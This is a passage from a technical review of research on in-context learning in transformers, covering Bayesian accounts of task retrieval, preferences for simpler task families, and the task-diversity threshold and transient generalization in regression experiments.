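Four examples are enough to choose the cluster, but the centre needs 16 to move halfway to the data. Lin and Lee call the phase in which reweighting dominates *task retrieval* and the phase in which shifting dominates *task learning*. The phases separate because the log-odds at first grow in proportion to the number of examples *k*, however narrow the clusters are, whereas shifting takes about σ_y²/σ_w² examples, which quadruples when the clusters are half as wide.

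If the clusters have zero width, the result is the memorizing predictor for a pool of the cluster centres. A single broad cluster gives a generalizing predictor. With narrow clusters, one fixed prior can therefore produce forecasts that resemble memorizing early in a sequence and generalizing later. A network tested only on short contexts might look like a memorizer for this reason alone.

Retrieval can also pick the wrong cluster. In another of Lin and Lee's examples, one cluster pairs inputs around +1 with a weight of −1, and another pairs inputs around −1 with a weight of +1. The test sequences combine inputs around +1 with a weight of +1. In the one-dimensional version, each example's input favours the first cluster by 2 nats on average, while its label favours the second by only 1 nat because the labels are noisy. The predictor therefore assigns more probability to the first cluster,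 which has the wrong weight, as examples accumulate. With σ_w = 0.05 and σ_y = 2, it takes about 800 examples to move that cluster's weight estimate halfway from −1 to +1. The error first rises with more context and then falls, which Lin and Lee call early ascent.

They suggest that the same effect explains a puzzling result for GPT-3. Its accuracy on the word-prediction test LAMBADA was 76.2% without examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. These three numbers fit equally well with an earlier explanation, that the unfamiliar format of the prompt lowers accuracy at first.

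In their experiment with GPT-4, the examples in the prompt followed a modified version of addition. The share of answers equal to the ordinary sum rose from 25% with no examples to 66% with two, then fell to 15% with 16. The share that followed the modified rule was 0%, 4% and 83% at the same points. This matches the predicted order, in which the model first retrieves a familiar task and then learns the new one. But nobody knows GPT-4's prior, so the experiment can't test the predicted rates. The theory assumes an optimally trained predictor, linear tasks, clusters of equal width and test labels without noise.

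### Why the simpler family wins

Lin and Lee's clusters all have the same number of parameters. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies task families where one contains the other, such as Markov chains of different orders. In a chain of order *s*, the next symbol depends on the last *s* symbols. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference, so the larger family always fits at least as well.

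One study trained a transformer on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains over three symbols, with a new random transition matrix for each 300-token sequence. On new order-1 sequences, the transformer's predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. On order-3 sequences, they matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols. With a mixture of orders 1 and 2, the predictions likewise matched the frequencies based on the current symbol for order-1 sequences and on the last two symbols for order-2 sequences.

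The marginal likelihood explains this preference. If a family has *d* free parameters, then after *n* observations only parameter values within roughly 1/√n of the best fit, in each of *d* directions, still have an appreciable likelihood. They make up a share of the prior proportional to n^(−d/2), so

ln p(context | family) ≈ ln(likelihood of the best fit) − (d/2) ln n

A binary Markov chain of order 1 has two parameters, the probabilities of a 1 after a 0 and after a 1. A chain of order 2 has four. Both families fit a sequence of length n from an order-1 chain about equally well, so their log marginal likelihoods differ mainly by the penalty for the two extra parameters, which is about ln n. At n = 200 this is 5.3 nats, or odds of about 200 to 1 for the simpler family.

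Those odds are too high because the approximation drops constants that don't grow with *n*. With uniform priors for the transition probabilities and 200 transitions in which all combinations of symbols are equally common, the exact marginal likelihoods differ by 2.8 nats, or odds of about 17 to 1. On a typical order-1 sequence, the order-2 family also fits about 1 nat better by chance, which lowers the odds to around 6 to 1. The approximation is even rougher for order-3 chains over three symbols, because each of the 27 possible histories occurs only about 11 times in 300 tokens.

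If the chain is of order 2, the better fit eventually outweighs the penalty, because its advantage grows in proportion to *n* and the penalty only with ln *n*. A weak dependence that improves the fit by 0.005 nats per token adds half a nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 2,000, while ln *n* rises from 4.6 to 7.6.

The preference depends on the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained a network only on order-3 chains, it kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences. Panwar and colleagues found the same dependence with sums of sine waves, where the network preferred low frequencies only if they had dominated its training data. So this preference comes from the prior over families and is separate from any tendency of training to find simple solutions first.

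The mixture proportions had an effect that Bayes' rule doesn't explain. As the share of order-1 sequences in training rose towards 90%, the network had increasing difficulty learning the order-3 statistics. Prior odds of 9 to 1 amount to only 2.2 nats, and the evidence in a long order-3 sequence normally outweighs that, so the difficulty must come from training. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences per step, reduced the difficulty.

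Deora and colleagues compare the network's forecasts with the frequencies for each order, not with the two-level posterior predictive. Their experiments therefore show which family the network settles on, but not whether its confidence in that family grows at the right rate. On order-2 sequences, which were absent from training, its forecasts were about equally far from the order-2 and order-3 frequencies. A comparison with exact Bayes would show whether this is an error or the right amount of uncertainty about the order.

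Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in noise-free linear regression, where the true weight vector uses either all *d* inputs or only the first half. With more than *d*/2 but fewer than *d* examples, both families can fit a sequence from the simpler one perfectly, and the network's predictions matched the simpler fit. They derive this from a ratio of two probability densities, but the densities are over spaces of different dimension and can't be compared. A stronger result follows directly, because with more than *d*/2 examples, a weight vector from the full family has zero probability of producing labels that the first half of the inputs can fit exactly. A perfect fit by the simpler family therefore identifies it as the source of the sequence, so regression reveals less about the penalty than Markov chains do.

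### How quickly the family becomes clear

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Tomoya Wakayama and Taiji Suzuki separate the errors that more training can remove from those that only more context can. Let *f*(*x*) be the true function value, without label noise. The mean squared error then has two parts:

mean squared error = mean of (network's forecast − Bayesian forecast)² + mean posterior variance of f(x)

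The first part is the *Bayes gap*, the squared-error counterpart of Feder and Urbanke's measure. The second is the *posterior variance*, the expected squared error that even the best predictor would have given the same context. The cross-term is zero because the Bayesian forecast is the posterior mean, so the true value's deviation from it averages to zero for any given context.

They prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap that falls as the number and length of the training sequences increase. The proof covers only a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example. In experiments with an ordinary transformer, a formula with the same form as the bound accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas that used only the number of sequences or only their length accounted for 3% or less.

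The posterior variance contains uncertainty about the family and uncertainty about the parameters. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that it is at most the minimax risk of the true family, which is the worst-case error of the best predictor that knows the family, plus

5B² × [ ((1 − α)/α) × e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) × e^(−Ck) ]

Here *k* is the number of examples, *T* the number of families, α the prior probability of the true family, and *B* a limit on the size of the functions. The added term shrinks exponentially as *k* grows, while parameter uncertainty in ordinary regression with noisy labels shrinks only like 1/*k*, as does uncertainty about a coin's bias.

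The theorem requires that there are finitely many families, that the functions are bounded, and that the examples are independent given the task. At every new example, each wrong family must also predict worse than the true one by at least *D* nats on average, regardless of the earlier examples. Strongly misleading examples must be rare. The constant *C* depends on *D* and on how much the evidence fluctuates.

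A fixed *D* is a strong requirement. It fails for Deora and colleagues' nested families, because the larger family gradually learns that the older symbols are irrelevant and its forecasts converge to the correct ones. It fails for Lin and Lee's clusters too, since each cluster gives some probability to weights near the true one. In the example with the unknown number, the log-odds never exceed 19 nats, however many labels arrive. The rate at which confidence in the family should grow therefore depends on how the families overlap:

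| Wrong family | Log-odds for the true family after *n* observations |
|---|---|
| Contains no task that matches the true one | Grow in proportion to *n* |
| Contains the true task but has extra parameters | Grow like half the number of extra parameters × ln *n* |
| Covers the same tasks with different prior densities | Level off |

Feder and Urbanke's pooled families include a pair of the last kind, which is why even unlimited data couldn't always separate them.

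Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments use families that are easy to tell apart, such as linear functions and functions of tanh(*x*), with five weights each. In a version with three families and little label noise, the wrong families had a total posterior probability of 0.067 after three examples and 0.001 after five. After five examples, the squared error was still 0.109 for the two-level Bayesian predictor and 0.156 for the transformer, compared with 0.013 for a Bayesian predictor given the correct family. A small probability on the wrong families can still cause most of the error if their predictions are far off. With five times as much label noise, the two Bayesian errors were almost equal, at 0.317 and 0.314, because most of the error then came from the noise.

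Related theory goes beyond a finite list of families. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes a result by Ma and colleagues for a prior that mixes functions of different smoothness. Training on such a prior achieves optimal error rates even when the smoothness is not known in advance, as long as the test distribution stays close to the prior.

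### Priors supplied in the context

In all these experiments the prior is fixed once training ends. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a transformer to infer its prior from the context. For each training sequence they drew a number μ between −8 and 8, then drew 21 regression tasks, each with eight weights scattered around μ with standard deviation 1. The sequence began with 50 examples from each of the first 20 tasks. The 21st task was the target, and only predictions on it counted towards the loss. Special tokens marked where each dataset began.

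This adds a third level to the posterior, since the network must infer μ from the prefix, the target's weights from μ and the target's examples, and the next label from those weights. Fifty examples determine a task's eight weights closely, so the prefix's 20 tasks provide about 160 draws around μ, enough to determine μ to within about 0.08. Without the prefix, μ has a standard deviation of 4.6 before the first target example.

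Zhu and colleagues compared the network with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method that approaches exact Bayesian inference. In linear regression, the network closely matched an MCMC predictor that had the same prefix and knew the form of the prior. A network trained without prefixes did worse. In logistic regression, where the labels are binary, this network did clearly worse with five target examples but no worse with 20, as one would expect if the prior gets less weight as examples are added.

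A network might instead treat the prefix as more examples of the target task, in which case 1,000 prefix examples would outweigh five from the target. To check this, Zhu and colleagues kept the target examples fixed and replaced the prefix. The network's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor given the true prior than to those of a predictor that pooled all the data.

Zhu and colleagues' network was trained on sequences with many different priors, so its context only has to select one of them. This difference in training explains why their result is consistent with Genewein and colleagues' finding that no prefix could give a coin network a two-peaked prior. Selection also worked somewhat beyond the training range. When μ lay outside that range, the network did better with few target examples than the MCMC predictor, which gives such values zero probability. With heavy-tailed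 priors, in which extreme weights are common, the network and the MCMC predictor failed in nearly the same places. After training on light tails alone, both handled moderately heavy tails but not tails so heavy that the variance is undefined.

Zhu and colleagues found that supplying a prior can make predictions of real air temperatures much worse. They supplied it as a prefix of two datasets from the same region at other times. When training covered all of 2019, the prefix improved the average log loss on test data from −2.02 to −2.33 (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). In a second experiment, they trained only on the first half of the year. The prefix still improved the loss on validation data from the last two weeks of June, from −1.28 to −2.06, but it raised the loss on test data from July to December from −0.39 to 7.13.

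## Linear regression with a limited set of training tasks

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a newly drawn task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers only on a fixed pool of regression tasks, then tested them on tasks outside it. The idea of a diversity threshold comes from this experiment.

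### The experiment and its reference predictors

A task is a vector *w* of eight weights, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. A sequence contains 16 pairs, each with an input *x* of eight standard normal numbers and a label y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The network predicts each label from its input and the preceding pairs, so it has no examples for the first prediction and 15 for the last. Training minimizes the squared error averaged over all 16 predictions.

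The main network had 8 layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. The largest pool had 2²⁰ tasks, about a million. Only the weight vectors repeated, while the inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so the network could memorize tasks but would gain nothing from memorizing sequences.

Both reference predictors estimate the weight vector from the context and forecast ŵ·x for the new input. The memorizing predictor averages the weight vectors w₁, w₂, … in the pool:

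ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢ,  πᵢ ∝ exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

A pool task's weight falls exponentially as its squared error on the context grows. With σ² = 0.25, each extra unit of squared error divides the weight by about 7.4.

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is the posterior mean when the prior for *w* is the full normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of *X* are the inputs in the context, and *y* lists their labels. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution with fewer than eight examples. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, the prior mean, and the estimate stays at zero in any direction the inputs have not yet covered. The prior therefore matters most in the first half of a sequence.

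### A new task between two pool tasks

The difference between the two formulas is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the pool contains the weights −1 and +1, and the new task has weight 0.2. Suppose also that every input is −1 or +1 and that the noise averages out. The log-odds of the +1 task are then 2Σxy/σ² and rise by 1.6 nats per example.

| Examples | Posterior probability of +1 | Memorizing estimate | Ridge estimate |
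|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 15 | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The memorizing predictor's error in the weight grows from 0.2 to 0.8, so ignoring the context would have given a smaller error. If the new weight were exactly 0, the noise would determine which pool task becomes most probable, as it does for the two-coin predictor given a fair coin.

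A large pool removes this problem for coins, but for weight vectors in eight dimensions the problem shrinks far more slowly as the pool grows. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 16,384 pool tasks is about 1 away from a typical new task, whose weight vector has a length of about 2.8. Relying on that neighbour adds a squared error of about 1 to each prediction, four times the noise variance. Halving the distance takes 256 (2⁸) times as many tasks. The two predictors therefore still differ clearly on new tasks when the pool holds many thousands of tasks, so comparing both with the network can show which one it matches more closely.

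### The threshold

With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the memorizing predictor, near the optimum on pool tasks but far from it on new ones. With larger pools, the network began to do much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on pool tasks. With the largest pools, its error was close to that of ridge regression on both pool and new tasks. The term "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers to this departure from the pool prior.

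With a fixed amount of training, the network shifts gradually from the memorizing predictor to ridge regression as the pool of tasks grows. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper boundary by testing which predictor the network moves towards with more training. They kept the pool fixed and raised the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and 1,024. More sequences per task should make the pool easier to learn, and with pools of up to 16,384 tasks the network did move towards the memorizing predictor. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved towards ridge regression, even on pool tasks, where ridge regression has the higher loss. The threshold is the pool size at which the direction reverses.

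Doubling the number of steps put the reversal in the same place as doubling the batch size. Networks that saw the same number of sequences per task also behaved alike at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, so the amount of data matters here rather than the batch size itself. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the gradual change would become a sharp transition with unlimited data. They extrapolate from a fourfold range of data in the main network.

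Another test used tasks on a path between two pool tasks, with the task vectors rescaled to a typical length. Two random vectors in eight dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the middle of such a path is typically about 2.2 away from either end. With 32 pool tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor along the whole path and did badly in the middle. With 1,024, it did better in the middle than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression there.

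Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network trained on a large pool still memorizes the tasks but stores each one imprecisely. Its effective prior would then be a set of blurred points, which would cover new tasks better than sharp ones. They built a predictor that replaces each pool task with a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. With 8,192 or more tasks in the pool, the network still had a lower error than this predictor. The result rules out the simplest version of the idea, in which every task is blurred equally, but the network could store tasks imprecisely in other ways.

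### Is the network merely undertrained?

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network trained on more tasks than the threshold would approach the memorizing predictor with more training. They used a smaller network with 4 layers and width 64, whose threshold lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Training it on eight times as many sequences as the baseline did not change the threshold.

In the learning curves for pools below the threshold, the small network's predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which they turned away was proportional to the pool size to the power 0.47, so doubling the pool delayed the turn by only 39%. If this had continued, a pool of 4,096 would have turned after about twice as many steps as a pool of 1,024. But the networks with more than 1,024 tasks kept approaching ridge regression for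 all 2 million steps. This is good evidence that the larger pools did not merely delay the turn. However, as the paper also notes, the learning rate decreased to zero over the run, which may have frozen networks that would otherwise have turned late.

The weights support the same reading. Averaging the weights of a small network trained on 8,192 or more tasks with those of a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks produced a network with almost no higher loss than the originals. This increase in loss, called a loss barrier, was large when the first network had been trained on fewer tasks.

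### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the search for the threshold under several changes.

| Set-up | Threshold, in pool tasks |
|---|---|
| Main network, 8 layers, width 128 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Main network, wider residual stream | Unchanged |
| Main network, stronger weight decay | Lower |
| Main network, weights drawn from a Laplace distribution | 16,384 to 32,768 |
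| Small network, 4 layers, width 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Small network, made wider or deeper | Higher |
| 12-layer network, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | About 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 |

Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions above it less accurate, so a lower threshold isn't necessarily an improvement. The Laplace distribution produces more extreme task weights than the normal distribution, and ridge regression is no longer optimal for it. Above the threshold, the network still approached the accuracy of one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks, so it had apparently learned the distribution the pool was drawn from.

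The rows for network size suggest that more capacity raises the threshold only up to a point. With the usual GPT-2 proportions, the small network has about 0.2 million weights in its layers and the main one has 1.6 million. The main network is eight times as large and its threshold is eight times as high, as one would expect if a network could store a fixed number of tasks per weight. But the 12-layer network, with about 9.4 million weights, has a threshold of only about 16,000 in eight dimensions. Its lower learning rate makes the comparison imperfect, but widening the main network didn't raise the threshold either, so something other than storage space seems to limit the larger networks.

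In the last row, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the threshold. The memorizing predictor would need a pool that grows exponentially with dimension to cover new tasks equally well. With 2²⁰ tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the dimension increased.

### Ridge-like behaviour that fades

Panwar and colleagues had also noticed that networks trained on task pools of intermediate size first get better and then worse on new tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this transience in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their transformer had 2 layers and 2.65 million parameters. The tasks again had eight weights and 16 pairs per sequence, with a noise variance of 0.125. They trained the model for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences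 each, which is slightly more data than in Raventós and colleagues' standard run.

| Pool tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge-like |
| 724 | 39,900 | Ridge-like |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge-like |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | Ridge-like |

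A network trained on 128 tasks therefore performed best on new tasks a tenth of the way through training, then got worse at them for the rest of training. Monitoring its loss on the training tasks would not have revealed this decline, because specializing in those tasks lowers that loss.

Carroll and colleagues put the threshold at 362 tasks, far below the 16,384 to 32,768 of the earlier experiment, but they use a different architecture and criterion. They classify a network by its behavior at the end of training, while Raventós and colleagues look at how its behavior would change with more training. In the table, the best step jumps from 39,900 to 145,300 between 724 and 1,024 tasks, which resembles the break in the earlier learning curves. By Raventós and colleagues' stricter criterion, the threshold here may be closer to 1,000, although the lowest point of a nearly flat curve is hard to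 locate. Either way, the number of tasks needed is not fixed for linear regression, and it means little without the network and the training length.

To follow the change on pool tasks as well, Carroll and colleagues recorded every saved network's predictions on the same 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. As the pool grew towards the threshold, the path to memorizing bent further towards ridge regression. The first two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and principal component analysis can produce such bends even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues warn of this and trust the bends only because the loss on new tasks shows the same turning points.

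### Loss against complexity

If memorizing gives the lower training loss, why does the network go near ridge regression at all? And if ridge regression is easier to find, why does the network leave it? Carroll and colleagues answer both questions with a result from Bayesian statistics about the weights of the network. Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen *n* training sequences and compares two regions of weight space, one for each solution. The negative log of a region's posterior probability is, up to a constant and smaller terms,

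n × loss + λ × ln n

The local learning coefficient λ is an effective count of the parameters that a solution has to set precisely. In simple models it equals half the number of parameters, so the formula contains the same penalty that favoured the simpler of two nested Markov families. Here, however, the choice is among network weights during training, and the evidence is the whole training set instead of one context.

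If memorizing has the lower loss but the higher λ, ridge regression is ahead as long as

(ln n) / n > (loss of ridge − loss of memorizing) / (λ of memorizing − λ of ridge)

The left side shrinks as *n* grows, so the preference eventually switches. For example, with a loss difference of 0.001 and a difference of 50 in λ, the switch would come at about 670,000 sequences. With the same difference in λ, a loss difference of 0.0001 would delay it to about 8 million. A larger pool brings the two losses closer together, so ridge-like behaviour should last longer. With a very small pool, memorizing is more accurate and simpler, so the network should memorize without a ridge-like phase first.

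Carroll and colleagues checked both quantities. The loss difference between the ideal predictors does shrink as the pool grows. They estimated λ for trained networks by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Among networks that ended up memorizing, λ increased with pool size and passed the value for ridge-like networks around the pool size where transience begins. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which may mean that these networks memorize only approximately.

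The measurements fit the explanation, but gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and one of the formula's predictions fails. The formula implies that a network will eventually memorize any finite pool of tasks, however large, but networks above the threshold kept performing ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as possible reasons, but leave the question open. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds instead of one. At the lower threshold, memorizing becomes slower to learn than generalizing, which makes generalization transient. At the higher one, the network probably can no longer represent and retrieve all the tasks, so generalization stops being transient.

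### Pools that change during training

All these networks were trained on a fixed pool of tasks. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) trained 8-layer transformers on regression with a pool that changed during training. The pool held 2 to 4,096 tasks at any one time, and they changed it in two ways.

In the first version, every weight vector drifted a little at each training step:

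w ← (1 − γ/2) w + √γ × (standard normal noise)

An additional accept-or-reject step kept the long-run distribution of each task normal. The step size γ sets how fast a task changes. A task loses most of its resemblance to its starting point after about 2/γ steps, which is 20,000 steps for γ = 0.0001 and 200 for γ = 0.01. In the second version, each task stayed fixed for a while and then jumped to a new random vector, taking up to 1,000 values during training.

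In both versions, networks switched from memorizing to ridge-like behaviour at smaller pool sizes when the pool changed faster. At a pool size of 32, networks with no drift or with γ = 0.0001 predicted like the memorizing predictor for the current pool, and kept up with the pool as it moved. At γ = 0.001 and above, they behaved more like ridge regression. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues also recovered the implied prior from the network's own continuations, as in the coin experiment. At low speeds that prior followed the moving pool, at intermediate speeds it lay between the pool and the full normal distribution, and at the highest speed it closely matched the normal distribution. The recovered priors come from a single training run per speed. Training became unstable when pools were very small and changed very fast.

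The experiment challenges the Bayesian account of training. A Bayesian learner that treats its training sequences as exchangeable reaches the same posterior regardless of their order. Over a long run, a drifting task pool covers the whole normal distribution, so such a learner should end up with ridge regression at any drift speed. The networks instead kept memorizing the current pool for hundreds of thousands of steps. The trade-off between loss and complexity is therefore at most an analogy for what gradient descent does.

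Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues also reject the idea that only the total number of tasks seen matters, because many of their networks saw more tasks in total than the threshold for a fixed pool and still memorized. The jumping tasks are good evidence for this because they can be counted directly. The drifting tasks are weaker evidence. The researchers assume that a drifting task becomes a new one after a small, constant number of steps, but at γ = 0.0001 it takes tens of thousands, so the total is far lower than they suppose.

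Two explanations remain possible. The network may respond to the number of tasks it has seen recently, having forgotten the older ones. Or training may favour solutions that don't need constant relearning, such as ridge regression, which stays correct as the pool of tasks changes. Changing the pool faster increases both the number of recent tasks and the amount of relearning needed, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper suggests cycling through a fixed set of tasks, which would make memorizing the current ones unstable without adding new tasks.

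### What solvable models reproduce

Theorists have tried to derive the threshold instead of measuring it, and for that they need a network simple enough to solve. The usual choice is a single layer of linear attention, which drops the softmax and the MLP. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, reduce its forecast, apart from one extra term, to

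forecast = xᵀ Γ × (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼ

where *n* is the number of examples and Γ is a matrix that training sets once and for all. Ridge regression has a similar form, but in place of Γ it has an inverse matrix that it recomputes from each context. Since the forecast is linear in Γ, training becomes an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution.

Lu and colleagues then let the dimension go to infinity, with the pool size and context length growing in proportion to it and the number of training sequences growing with its square. In this limit they find a transition between a regime where the model does better on the training tasks and one where it does equally well on new tasks. The transition occurs when the pool size is of the same order as the dimension. Consistent with this, Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold doubles when the dimension does, but the scale is quite different,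 since their main network needed at least 2,000 tasks per dimension.

The formula shows why, since a fixed matrix can record the directions in which the pool tasks vary but can't store a list of tasks and select one, which requires the exponential weights πᵢ. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for linear attention when the tasks come from a mixture of low-dimensional subspaces. The trained model handles any new task within the combined span of those subspaces, even in regions that contained no training tasks, and fails outside it. Eight random weight vectors already span all eight dimensions, but real transformers trained on 64 tasks still behaved like the memorizing predictor, so their threshold can't be the number of tasks needed to cover every direction.

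Kwon and colleagues use "diversity" to mean the variety of these subspaces, not pool size, and their model explains a different benefit of it, a shorter initial plateau in the loss. The plateau shortens when two groups of tasks share some directions, because the model learns the shared directions first and the rest quickly afterwards. The proof assumes unlimited data, two groups of equal dimension and a particular small initialization.

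Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the whole course of training for finite sizes. With ten-dimensional inputs, 100 examples per context and only 10 training tasks, the training error falls almost to zero while the error on new tasks rises. With 100 tasks, both errors fall. The labels have no noise, and each task appears in exactly one training sequence, so the number of tasks equals the number of training sequences. A model that "memorizes" 10 tasks has fitted 10 sequences with 110 parameters, as in ordinary overfitting. Raventós and colleagues' networks saw thousands of sequences from every task in their pool, so their failure on new tasks has another cause. Bai and Huang note that their transition isn't a phase transition in the strict sense, because it occurs at finite size, and they estimate the boundary with a rule of thumb.

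The sharp transitions may not fully carry over to softmax attention. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) derives them for linear attention but reports none in a one-layer softmax model, whose error on tasks outside the training distribution stayed above that of random guessing. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the theory to labels that depend nonlinearly on one projection of the input. In 24 dimensions, increasing the pool from 24 to 192 tasks narrowed the gap between errors on training tasks and new tasks. This again did not require the thousands of tasks per dimension that the full transformers needed.

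Linear attention also can't reproduce transience. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, point out that a model unable to represent the memorizing predictor can't switch to it when more data arrive. They leave regression aside and study sequences of symbols drawn independently from one of a pool of frequency tables, for which the generalizing predictor is Laplace's rule. Their theory doesn't simplify the attention layer. It asks how much data a learner needs for each solution, using the rule that estimating parameters costs about half the number of parameters per observation:

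extra loss of memorizing ≈ (tasks × symbols) / (2 × training tokens)

extra loss of generalizing ≈ symbols² / (2 × training tokens)

The first line follows from a Bayesian analysis of learning the pool. The second treats Laplace's rule as one member of a family of linear maps from counts to forecasts, and applying this analysis to a transformer is heuristic. Because the amount of data needed to learn the general rule doesn't depend on the pool size, a large pool leaves a period in which there is enough data to learn the general rule but not the pool. This period occurs when the number of tasks far exceeds the number of symbols divided by 2*G*, where *G* is how much Laplace's rule improves on a uniform forecast, in nats per token. For 32 symbols and sequences of 128 tokens, *G* is about 0.23, so the pool must contain well over 70 tasks. With 512 tasks, the period runs from roughly 17 to 128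 training sequences.

Cagnetta and Christensen tested this on one-layer transformers with ordinary training, varying the size of the training set. The loss on new tasks fell at a data size that didn't depend on the size of the task pool, then rose again once the training tokens outnumbered the number of tasks times the number of symbols. No parameter in the theory was fitted to these curves. Of the solvable models, this one comes closest to what trained transformers do, but its threshold has a different meaning. It is the pool size above which generalizing comes before memorizing. Memorizing still follows for every finite pool, and Cagnetta and Christensen call the transience of generalization inevitable as data grow, unless something limits the network or its training.

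The regression networks evidently reached such a limit. With 32,768 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' pool contained 262,144 weights, and the standard run supplied about 2 billion labels, or 7,800 for each weight. That is far more than a learner needs to memorize the pool, according to the parameter-counting argument, yet additional data moved the network towards ridge regression.

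## Urns, regression and classification: predicting which prior a network acts on

The regression experiments located thresholds for individual networks, and the results differed widely between set-ups. Wurgaft and colleagues looked for one formula to predict where a network falls between the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, using only the size of the task pool and the length of training, and tested it in three settings.

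### Three settings and their maps

The first setting replaces the coin with an urn that holds 8, 12 or 16 types of ball. Each task is one urn, and the proportions of balls in each urn in the pool are sampled uniformly from all possible proportions. Each sequence is 128 to 320 draws, with replacement, from one urn. The two predictors are the same as for coins, but extended to several types of ball.

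The second setting is linear regression with 8 to 16 weights and 16 to 64 pairs per sequence. The two predictors are again ridge regression and the weighted average over pool tasks. With eight weights, the noise variance is 1/32, an eighth of its value in Raventós and colleagues' experiment.

In the third setting, classification, each task is a random vector, called an item, with a label of 0 or 1. A sequence contains noisy copies of many items from the pool with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of those items, whose label the network must predict. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and compares this last copy with every item in the pool. The generalizing predictor compares it only with the items in the context and copies the label of a similar one, so it also works for items outside the pool.

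Classification fits the scheme less well than the other two settings. The last item always repeats one from the context, so the exact Bayesian forecast for the training sequences would use the context to rule out most of a large pool. The memorizing predictor doesn't do this, so although it is a plausible strategy for a network, it does not necessarily have the lowest possible training loss.

For each combination of settings, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 small transformers on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They compared the saved networks with both predictors and plotted the relative distance against training time and pool size. In all three settings, the plot has a memorizing region at small pool sizes and a generalizing region at large ones. Networks trained on intermediate pools start in the generalizing region and later cross into the memorizing one. The diversity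 threshold and transience are therefore crossings of the same boundary, the first by changing the pool size and the second by training for longer.

### A weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. They borrow the idea from rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to an environment under limited resources. If M and G are the forecasts of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, the network's forecast should be

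forecast = p × M + (1 − p) × G,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Here *p* is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor given the training data, and η is the corresponding log-odds. In the example with three pool coins, the two predictors forecast 0.58 and 0.68 after 14 heads in 20 tosses, so with *p* = 0.8 the network should forecast 0.60.

The model is hierarchical because each predictor already averages over tasks, using the context as evidence, and a second average over the predictors uses the training data as evidence. The log-odds after *N* training steps on a pool of *D* tasks are

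η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule: the posterior log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio of the training data plus the log prior odds. Log loss is a negative log-likelihood, so if the generalizing predictor's average loss exceeds the memorizing predictor's by ΔL(D), *n* observations favour the memorizing predictor by n × ΔL(D) nats. A perfect Bayesian learner would give every observation full weight.

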